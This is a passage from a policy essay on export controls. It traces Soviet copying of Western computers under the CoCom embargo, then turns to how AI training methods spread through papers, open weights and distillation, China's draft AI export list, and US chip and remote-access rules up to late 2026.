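Mountain's estimate of two to five years and the Pentagon's of 10 to 12 came from the same department and covered nearly the same field at nearly the same time. They can't both be right unless they measure different things. Both also came from officials with a stake in the answer. Mountain was judging a programme that he ran. By 1985 the Pentagon wanted tighter controls, and a lead halved by Western equipment strongly supported its case. Even the National Academy panel relied on Pentagon studies when it reported that the controls were worth $500 million to $1 billion a year, the amount the Soviet military would save if it could get the technology it was missing.

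Soviet records are more convincing. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, collected requests from a dozen industries for Western hardware and documents and assigned them to the intelligence services and other agencies. By its own count, it fully or partly satisfied about a third of the requests each year. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their successes, so the true share may have been lower. Western controls and counterintelligence presumably caused some of the failures, but a lack of money must have caused others.

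The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. None of the lead estimates supports a firmer conclusion.

### How Soviet engineers copied a computer

In the mid-1960s Soviet institutes were building several families of computer to their own designs. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, a range of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet economic plan for 1966 called for a similar range, which became known as Ryad, or "row". The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* is an account of this history by the engineer who led the pilot project.

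The project's first decision was how closely to follow a foreign machine. Many engineers wanted to take IBM's general idea and improve on it. In January 1967 a commission chaired by the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn insisted on reproducing the IBM machine's structure exactly, so that programs written for the original would run on the copy. Any improvement that changed how the machine executed instructions could have stopped those programs from running.

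Next, the team had to find out precisely what it was copying. One engineer studied the processor and another the connections to outside devices, and they worked out which IBM technical documents they had and which they still needed. Much of this material was not secret, since IBM had to supply manuals to customers all over the world, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them. The team also wanted real IBM machines to examine because the manuals were incomplete.

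The engineers then designed their own hardware to run IBM's instruction set. Such a copy has to respond to every instruction as the original would, but it can use different parts. The Soviet Union shared the design work and production with its Eastern European allies, and the models sold under a common name.

The Soviet government didn't settle on IBM's design until the end of 1969. It had considered cheaper licences from the British company ICL and from Siemens of West Germany, but never got the foreign currency for them. The date is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior official had leaked the choice of IBM's design about five years earlier, and a separate CIA study inferred that work on some models must have started before 1969. The Soviet models reached their first users seven to eight years after IBM's, and much of that delay was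 spent deciding what to copy.

Chips required more literal copying. Engineers had to trace the connections on the original, work out how the circuit functioned, and then master the steps for producing it in silicon. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to do this for a microprocessor. The Soviet K580 was a close copy of Intel's 8080A, with a part number based on Intel's, but its designers had to adapt the circuit to what Soviet factories could make.

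Copying chips also required equipment, which the Soviets copied or acquired illegally. The Military-Industrial Commission obtained a memory-chip tester made by the American company Fairchild, and Soviet engineers used its design for one of their own. The Pentagon believed that this saved several hundred person-years of work, and the original could also help engineers copy other chips. The Soviet trade ministry ran a separate operation through dummy companies and brokers to get equipment it needed in quantity. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating the slices cut from them.

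### What copying gained and what it cost

Software was the main benefit the Soviet Union got from copying Western computers. The leader of the Ryad pilot project recalled that nobody in the country was then making a serious attempt to write original operating systems, database programs or other such software. Copying IBM's machine provided all of these at once. The CIA believed that by the mid-1980s the Eastern bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. The SM-3 and SM-4, which Soviet engineers modelled on minicomputers from the American company DEC, ran DEC's programs without changes. The SM-1 and SM-2 followed a Hewlett-Packard design but couldn't run Hewlett-Packard's software, so much of the benefit of copying was lost.

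Copying a known design also greatly reduces risk. Engineers already know that the design can work, and they can skip the dead ends that the original designers explored. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years in developing a counterpart.

In some cases a copy was all the Soviet Union needed. American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one apart and copied it. The copy, the Tu-4, was flying by 1947 and gave the Soviet Union a long-range bomber that could carry an atomic bomb. The project had the highest priority and a single fixed design to copy. Several hundred aircraft were enough to make a difference, so it didn't matter much that the Americans were already working on a better bomber.

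Computers improved too quickly for this to work as a permanent strategy. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying condemned the Soviet Union to backwardness, because by the time engineers had reproduced a Western production line, the West had moved on. A little arithmetic shows why. If a copy takes d years and the leader's products improve by a factor of g each year, the copyist is always behind by a factor of

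g^d

If chips double in capacity every two years, g is about 1.41, and a copyist who takes five years stays behind by a factor of 5.7. Copying faster narrows the gap but can't close it, because the copyist has to wait for a chip to copy. The formula also assumes that copying always takes the same time, but it was getting harder. In 1985 the Pentagon expected the Soviet lag to grow because the newest chips had hundreds of thousands of connections.

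Low output was also a bigger problem for the Soviet Union than its lag in years. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower. A Soviet plant in Kyiv expected to build 500 SM-4 minicomputers in 1981, the year DEC's worldwide total reached almost 100,000. Including quantity, quality and cost in the CIA's comparison of large computers would have increased the Soviet lag from seven or eight years to eleven or twelve.

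Low output also made quality harder to improve. American manufacturers said that making enormous numbers of chips quickly showed them which production steps caused defects. A factory that made few chips learned this more slowly, so a larger share of its chips failed. Soviet designers often spread a processor over several simple chips because their factories struggled to make one complex chip reliably. Officials reported similar trouble with yields and reliability on the SM line.

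It's harder to say what copying did to Soviet design. Ryad took money and engineers that might have gone into original machines, but by 1967 Soviet leaders had already concluded that the gap was growing under the old system. Original work continued. The M-10, a domestic design, may have been the most powerful computer in the country in the late 1970s. The Elbrus project, which borrowed some ideas from the American company Burroughs, was the most likely source of a first Soviet supercomputer, though that machine had still not arrived nine years after its American equivalent. Like the copies, these projects suffered from poor components and a shortage of software, so a purely domestic programme would probably have lagged too.

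### Know-how and products

Soviet factories had trouble copying chips even after taking them apart, which suggests that the most valuable part of the technology was tacit know-how, the skill in making something work that documents and samples don't convey. Someone who has run a production line for years may know which readings to distrust, or how a good batch looks halfway through, without ever writing it down.

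The Defense Science Board had made control of design and manufacturing know-how the basis of export policy in 1976. Its study is usually called the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Four groups looked at airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state electronics, and all four decided that controlling know-how mattered far more than controlling products. They described the detail of how to do things as "hard earned and hard learned". Nobody could take it back once it was released, and the recipient could build on it.

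The groups ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries. Complete factories built for a foreign buyer, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures came at the top. Sales of products without operating and maintenance data came near the bottom, along with brochures and trade exhibitions. The panel considered reverse engineering "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current methods. It therefore recommended freeing most products from control and concentrating on the channels through which people teach one another. The exceptions were products of direct military significance and "keystone" equipment, machines that complete a production line and have no ordinary substitute.

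This suited the companies whose executives sat on the panel, because they could have sold more products to the East while the government protected their methods. Soviet engineers had also copied a widely used family of chips from Texas Instruments itself, and began putting the copies into weapons at about the time Bucy signed the report.

The Pentagon's 1985 paper disagreed with the Bucy report on the central point. It found that most Soviet requests for "technology" were requests for hardware, and that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting the know-how behind them. The Toshiba case supports this by showing that a product can be worth controlling for what it does, even if the buyer will never be able to make one. The shipyard needed only to operate the milling machines, and the suppliers looked after the software.

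However, Soviet experience suggests that know-how was even harder to transfer than Bucy's panel thought. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory for plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory, from a Japanese company. The panel had ranked this kind of sale as the most effective way to transfer know-how. The company handed over the factory, in Yerevan, in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The factory was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5 percent of its rated output for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. Bucy's panel had said that a recipient needed good suppliers, but believed that the Soviet Union had them.

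### Whether CoCom worked

Galeev and Sastry write of the embargo that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they describe weak enforcement throughout and suggest at the end that CoCom's results were mixed. Marks goes further and credits export controls, along with NATO, with a key part in winning the Cold War. His evidence is that Russia after 1989 looked more like America in the early 1950s than like the West at the time. That shows how far the Soviet economy had fallen behind, but a badly run economy would have fallen behind even without an embargo.

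Lind and Mastanduno reply that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology that CoCom prohibited but failed to use it well. Managers had to meet output quotas, and adopting a new process put the quota at risk for little reward. Firms had few direct links, so improvements in one industry rarely spread to others. In a case that Hanson studied, managers of a Soviet chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify the use of both hands and the number of turns. Galeev and Sastry's own research in Soviet archives supports this argument. They found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee were all competing for the same IBM computer.

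*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) notes that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, yet the technology gap persisted throughout. If the embargo had been the main cause of the gap, ten years of looser rules should have made a visible difference. This evidence is not decisive, because imported equipment takes years to affect what a country can make, and the Soviets were smuggling the whole time. But according to the paper, even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls on Soviet technology found little evidence of a significant one.

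The two explanations also overlap more than this argument suggests. Tacit know-how spreads through contact with people who have it, and both the embargo and the Soviet Union's own isolation limited that contact. Marks concedes that Soviet isolation made CoCom's task much easier. An embargo would have the most lasting effect on an economy that, like the Soviet one, couldn't absorb new technology, because it couldn't use smuggled machines to build an industry that no longer needed them.

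On this reading, the embargo probably lengthened an existing Soviet lag by some years, and it had the most effect on production equipment, where the Soviet Union depended on foreign machines. Lind and Mastanduno would accept that controls likely mattered. They mainly object to using the result to forecast how controls will affect China, whose companies compete in world markets, hire engineers from foreign firms, and have often mastered the technologies they acquired. They also doubt that allies will cooperate as well as they did in CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

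Whether CoCom succeeded also depends on its purpose. It clearly failed to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, since the Soviets threatened NATO for four decades, but it may well have helped preserve the West's lead in the most advanced equipment. The CIA thought the Soviets had enough computers for small, high-priority projects, while everyone else went short. Missile guidance therefore suffered much less than the modernisation of industry.

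### Chips, methods and the cost of copying

Today's chip controls involve factories, finished chips and training methods, all of which a rival might copy or acquire. The Soviet record bears on each differently.

Making advanced chips still depends heavily on tacit know-how. A rival can learn a leading chip's design by photographing every layer, but not how to produce it with few defects. That skill comes with practice, so a rival that makes few chips will learn slowly. The Soviet experience therefore supports controls on chipmaking machines and on the engineers who service them, at least as a way to delay a rival. It supports them less strongly against a country that has good suppliers and a large home market to learn from.

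A finished AI chip is more like the milling machines in Leningrad, because the buyer can train a model with it without knowing how to make one. Bucy's preference for controlling know-how over products is therefore a poor argument for selling AI chips freely, and even his panel would have judged a product by what it enabled the buyer to do. The Soviet shortages also fit the earlier point that a rival short of chips may train a capable model but be unable to use it widely.

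Training methods are closest to software. The CIA observed in 1985 that a microprocessor took years to reverse engineer, whereas a novice with one copy of a program could make more immediately. A published training method is not quite that easy to reuse, because someone still has to write the code and make it work on a large scale. Some of the skill is tacit, which would help explain why companies with access to the same literature differ so much in efficiency. But a competent group can usually try out a published method without a special factory, exotic materials or foreign technicians.

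The formula for a copyist's lag shows that a short delay in methods can set a rival back nearly as much as a long delay in chips. If chips give 1.3 times as much computation for the same money each year, a rival five years behind in chips gets 3.7 times less computation from its budget. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, a rival that learns of them six months late needs 3.2 times as much computation for the same result.

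## How methods and capabilities spread: publication, open weights and distillation

Even a short delay in learning new methods can set a rival back, so the strength of compute controls depends partly on how fast methods spread. A published paper gives other developers the method. Open weights give them the finished capability, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters. Distillation lets them copy part of a stronger model's behaviour, usually without learning how its developer produced it.

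### What the receiver still has to supply

A paper saves the reader the research but not the training. In July 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model whose design closely followed one that DeepSeek had published about half a year earlier. Moonshot still had to train it. K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

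6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

A more efficient method reduces the computing power a developer needs. This greatly helps a company with thousands of chips, but a reader who has no chips can't use the method.

Open weights let people run a model without having to train it. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a K2 user would have to process some 46 trillion tokens to use as much compute as Moonshot did on training. Memory is the tighter limit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which just fits in a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. He writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run models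 as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier.

Using openly released weights is much faster than waiting for training to require less compute. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a group with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need three years to match the leader's present capability. If another developer releases comparable weights, the group can have that capability the same day. It can also fine-tune the model for its own purposes, but it can't make the next one, since most companies that release weights keep the training data and much of the training code private.

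Distillation falls somewhere in between. In early 2025 a team led by researchers at Stanford built a reasoning model called s1 by training an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions collected from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. Alibaba's original training run, by the same rule of thumb as before, took about 3.5 × 10^24, or more than 100,000 times as much. The team needed so little computation because Alibaba had already trained the base model and Google had already trained the teacher.

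DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation more directly by making two improved versions of the same 32-billion-parameter open model. It distilled its much larger R1 model into one and trained the other with reinforcement learning. The distilled version solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition, and the other solved 47%.

But distillation copies some things much better than others. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers reproduced its confident style, which impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. They concluded that a better base model would help more. Distillation has worked well for mathematics, probably because the base model already contains most of the necessary knowledge and the worked solutions train it to use that knowledge.

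### How much the leading laboratories still publish

Frontier companies used to describe their models in detail. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months. Major developers averaged 58 out of 100 on a transparency index run from Stanford in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, though the index's questions also changed. The fullest recent accounts of how to train a large model have come from Chinese companies and a few non-profits.

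These companies decide what to keep secret on commercial grounds, so they can end up publishing work that makes a government's controls harder to enforce. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites. Such a paper may reveal little to a competitor, but it is one of the most damaging things to publish if a verified cap is to hold, because it would help a state split a forbidden run into pieces too small for inspectors to notice.

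Secrecy has not always delayed the spread of methods for long either. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 but kept the method and the model's raw reasoning secret. Four months later, on the same day, DeepSeek and Moonshot published accounts of how they had trained their own reasoning models. They already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which was the most useful thing to know. The rediscovery may not have been fully independent, since OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but the published recipes relied mainly on reinforcement learning that others have since repeated.

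### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models have matched the best closed models after a short lag, and estimates of that lag have fallen. In late 2024 Epoch AI found that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the benchmark. A year later, using its combined index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Nearly all of the best Chinese models have open weights, but the last two estimates compare different sets of models, so the difference between them doesn't show that the lag grew.

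The real lag may be longer than the three to seven months measured on benchmarks, because developers can train for the tests and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Even twice that lag would be short compared with the years it takes to pass laws and negotiate treaties.

The lag also depends on a handful of companies that can afford large training runs and choose to give the resulting models away. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Denying China chips would then also slow the supply of open models to everyone else. I would not treat a company's forecast of how sanctions would affect it as a measurement, but a slowdown is plausible.

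Released weights also cannot be recalled. A compute threshold puts duties on the developer, so a regulator's best chance to act is before release. Released weights are a bigger problem for a verified cap, because inspectors can look for a large training run but cannot check every server that might hold a one-terabyte file. Barnett therefore argues that governments must prevent the training of a dangerous model, since restricting its use afterwards may be impossible.

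### Distillation by rivals

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The figures come from Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. At 2,000 tokens per reply, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could have helped considerably with later training, given how much s1 improved from 1,000 examples.

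According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported further industrial-scale distillation attempts in October and changed its service in response. Users can no longer edit conversation history in ways that help draw out the model's reasoning, and older models have less access to newer ones. Measures like these also hinder outside safety researchers, who edit conversations to see how a model behaves under pressure.

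The US government has moved more slowly than the companies. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026)). Zhou found that by mid-October the government had neither listed anyone over distillation nor issued a general policy on it. Days later, China's commerce ministry protested against an order that American civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, and against sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). By November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described a clampdown by both the government and American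 developers on tactics that Chinese companies had long relied on.

It is hard to say how many months this will delay the Chinese companies, because they can also learn from open models and their own reinforcement learning. A developer can't block distillation completely while selling access to the public, since a determined buyer can spread its questions over many accounts and resellers. The developer could keep its best model to itself, but then the model would earn it nothing directly.

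### Earlier attempts to restrict publication

American officials worried about open science long before they worried about AI. In August 1982 the Defense Department's objections led to the withdrawal of more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A month later a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published its answer to such worries, *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions:

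- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of the information, or the other countries that have it protect it equally well.

AI training methods arguably meet the first three conditions, with China in place of the Soviet Union. Most published methods fail the fourth, because Chinese companies publish many of the best methods themselves. An unpublished method that only one American company has might meet all four.

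President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach in NSDD-189, a directive issued in September 1985. It left the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and used classification where national security required control. It defined "fundamental research" as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. That definition covers a university paper on a new training method but not a frontier company's secret training methods.

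US export rules generally don't cover published technology or unclassified fundamental research intended for publication. An American company might therefore need a licence to send an unpublished method to a Chinese firm, but not to publish it in a paper. This exemption is deliberate, because a rule against publishing would restrict speech within the United States as well as exports.

The US government tried this arrangement with cryptography in the 1990s. It classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, even when the underlying mathematics was public. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached the internet and soon spread abroad. Investigators pursued him for about three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers overseas scanned it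 back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. He sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A divided appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court ruled. The case helped to end the controls but left no binding appellate precedent.

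PGP is only partly analogous to AI. Anyone with an ordinary computer could use PGP, but someone who reads a training paper still needs chips to apply it. Open weights are closer to PGP because the download is a working model. The legal argument for them is weaker, though, because the judge in Bernstein relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and no one reads model weights for that purpose.

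### Keeping methods inside the laboratory

The mildest proposal is for companies to protect their training methods as carefully as their weights, by letting fewer people know each secret and defending better against spies. This needs no new restrictions on anyone else, but it is difficult. Weights are a huge file that a company can try to keep from leaving its network, while someone may be able to explain the main idea behind a new method in a conversation. Taking a larger body of know-how leaves traces. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the systems that run them, which he had copied to a personal account.

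The benefit of better security depends on how fast rivals would find the method anyway. Suppose leaks and rediscovery happen independently and at steady rates, with an average wait of L years for a leak and D years for a rediscovery. The average delay is then

1 / (1/L + 1/D)

If a leak takes two years on average and rediscovery takes four months, as the history of reasoning models might suggest, the average delay before a method spreads is 3.4 months. Perfect security would raise it only to four months. If rediscovery also took two years, perfect security would double the delay from one year to two. Security is therefore most useful when a method is hard to find independently. Scale-dependent improvements may be hard to find because small tests can miss them.

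Secrecy hinders safety research. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, points out that testing a model for safety takes far less computing power than training it. Many more people can therefore do the testing if the weights are open. The outlet was defending Chinese policy, but the point is fair. Much academic work on how models work internally depends on open weights, and a company that hides its methods also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency rely on published details of models, so more secrecy would also make it even harder for a legislature to tell when its threshold is out of date.

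### Limits on research to protect a cap

MIRI, where Barnett works, goes further by proposing that states agree internationally to limit training and restrict research that undermines the limit, including work that raises general AI capabilities or improves distributed training. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

"A few months" looks too short if the limit has a good margin. In the earlier example of a hidden group of 100 chips, the margin lasted 1.8 years when the compute needed fell tenfold a year. If restrictions slowed research enough to cut that yearly fall to twofold, the same margin would last 4.8 years.

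Enforcement would have to focus on people, because about half the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight chips. He suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but acknowledges that they could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, or that a state could hide a programme in a classified facility. Relatively few people can push the frontier forward, though, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared from view. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov similarly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb after he saw that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped.

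Leaks would matter less than they do to a company, since the aim is to prevent the discovery, not hide it. Independent rediscovery is a bigger problem, because every capable researcher in every country would have to comply. Methods already published would also stay available. American courts might also resist such restrictions. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

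The restrictions could also block useful research. Barnett wants them to target only research that raises general capabilities, but a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too, so someone would have to decide which purpose counts. A narrow ban on distributed training seems easier to define and would do less damage.

### China's draft export list

On October 16, 2026, China proposed to control the export of AI know-how as well. Announcement No. 48 from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), issued jointly with the science ministry, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. It would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Xie and Huang (2026) in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue*. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) covers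 each item in the annex, and Yuyuan Tantian covers the rules on data and sensitive uses of agents.

| Technology | What the draft covers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations | Licence |
| Models offered as a service after training on state-designated data | "Core" data | Ban |
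| The same | "Important" data | Licence |
| Advanced agents | Plans of at least 20 steps, at least 60 agents at once, at least 200 tools | Licence, or a ban if mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| AI chip design | 14 nanometres or below | Licence |
| Computing clusters | Technology for linking more than 10,000 chips | Licence |
| AI for hacking | Finding vulnerabilities | Licence |
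| The same | Generating malicious code | Ban |

The test for large models is better designed than the American state laws in one respect. A model that needs much less compute still qualifies if it ranks in the top ten, so that part of the test keeps up with better algorithms without being amended. The test's compute figure is the same as California's and will go out of date in the same way. The ministry also promises to drop technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to the financial site JRJ's transcript of its answers (2026).

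However, the draft is deliberately weak at keeping methods secret. It does not cover technology already published in papers or released as open source. A company that wants to release a new restricted model openly would get a licence almost automatically. Foreign customers could still use restricted models over the internet, and so could still distil them. A foreign developer who worked out a method independently would be unaffected. The draft should therefore hinder safety research only slightly, except that cooperation on finding software vulnerabilities could need a licence.

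The draft does more to control deals. Since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. In July, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) had reported that officials wanted to cover foreign purchases of advanced start-ups. The cases that require registration don't include an engineer taking a job abroad, though the ministry can add more cases.

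The ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Public comment closed on November 15, and Token Runner had found no final list when it checked in late October. If Beijing adopts the draft, it will know about each major open release in advance and could later start refusing licences. Because so many of the best open models are Chinese, refusals would probably widen the gap between open and closed models more than anything Washington has done about distillation.

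### When AI systems do the research

All these proposals assume that people make the discoveries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, as central to the current debate over American technology controls. A laboratory whose models did most of its research could tell fewer employees about each method, which would reduce leaks. But a thief who took the weights would get the system that does the research as well as its results, and a rival with a comparable system might rediscover a method in weeks.

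MIRI's limits would weaken most, because interviews with scientists reveal little if a model can do the work. Barnett warns that such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, on far fewer chips than its training required. China's draft would restrict the export of advanced agents while still letting foreigners rent them online. In each case, control would shift from limiting what researchers know to limiting how many chips they can use to run models and test ideas.

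## What chip controls have done to Chinese AI

The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, although smuggling and rented data centres abroad have narrowed the gap. Chinese models have still stayed within several months of the best American ones. Distillation, smuggled chips and old stockpiles could also explain this, so it does not prove the common claim that efficient methods defeat chip controls.

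### How the controls changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's original rule, dated October 7, 2022, restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It covered chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as its H100 but exchanged data more slowly. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it.

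A new rule in October 2023 dropped the test for links and relied mainly on a rating called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The rule restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some lower-rated ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just under one of the lower limits. But TPP, like the old MTOPS rating, doesn't account for memory. When a model answers a question, the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. IFP found the H20 20% faster than the H100 at running finished models, though much slower at training them.

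In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used the time to stockpile a year's supply of the memory.

Washington then wavered. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, but in July it let sales resume. On January 13, 2026, it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, which rates almost seven times as high as the H20 (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) instead has officials review applications case by case. It limits shipments of a product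 to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and it requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, exports at the limit of half of American sales would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. But Beijing blocked Nvidia imports and pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and on November 17 Nvidia halted all sales to China.

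### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies had meanwhile found a legal way to use American chips without importing them. They rented computing power from data centres abroad, many of them in South-East Asia. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was mapping these rentals after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

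Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule that followed on November 19. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Sites that work together as one system count as one site. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

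The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, even if no Chinese customer is involved, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

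The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, so it will restrict less as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its efficient training, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s. A site with 750 H100s, which would not need a licence, could repeat that run in about five months. If methods became ten times as efficient over the next year, the same site could train an equally good model in about two weeks. Newer chips would not let a company fit more computing power under the threshold, because the limit is on total performance rather than the number of chips.

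The rule has other gaps. It depends on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese company might rent through an intermediary. It also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

Suppliers have nevertheless reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. The Commerce Department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Michael Parekh's *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. China's commerce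 ministry objected that the rule interferes with normal trade between Chinese companies and third countries.

### How much computing power China has

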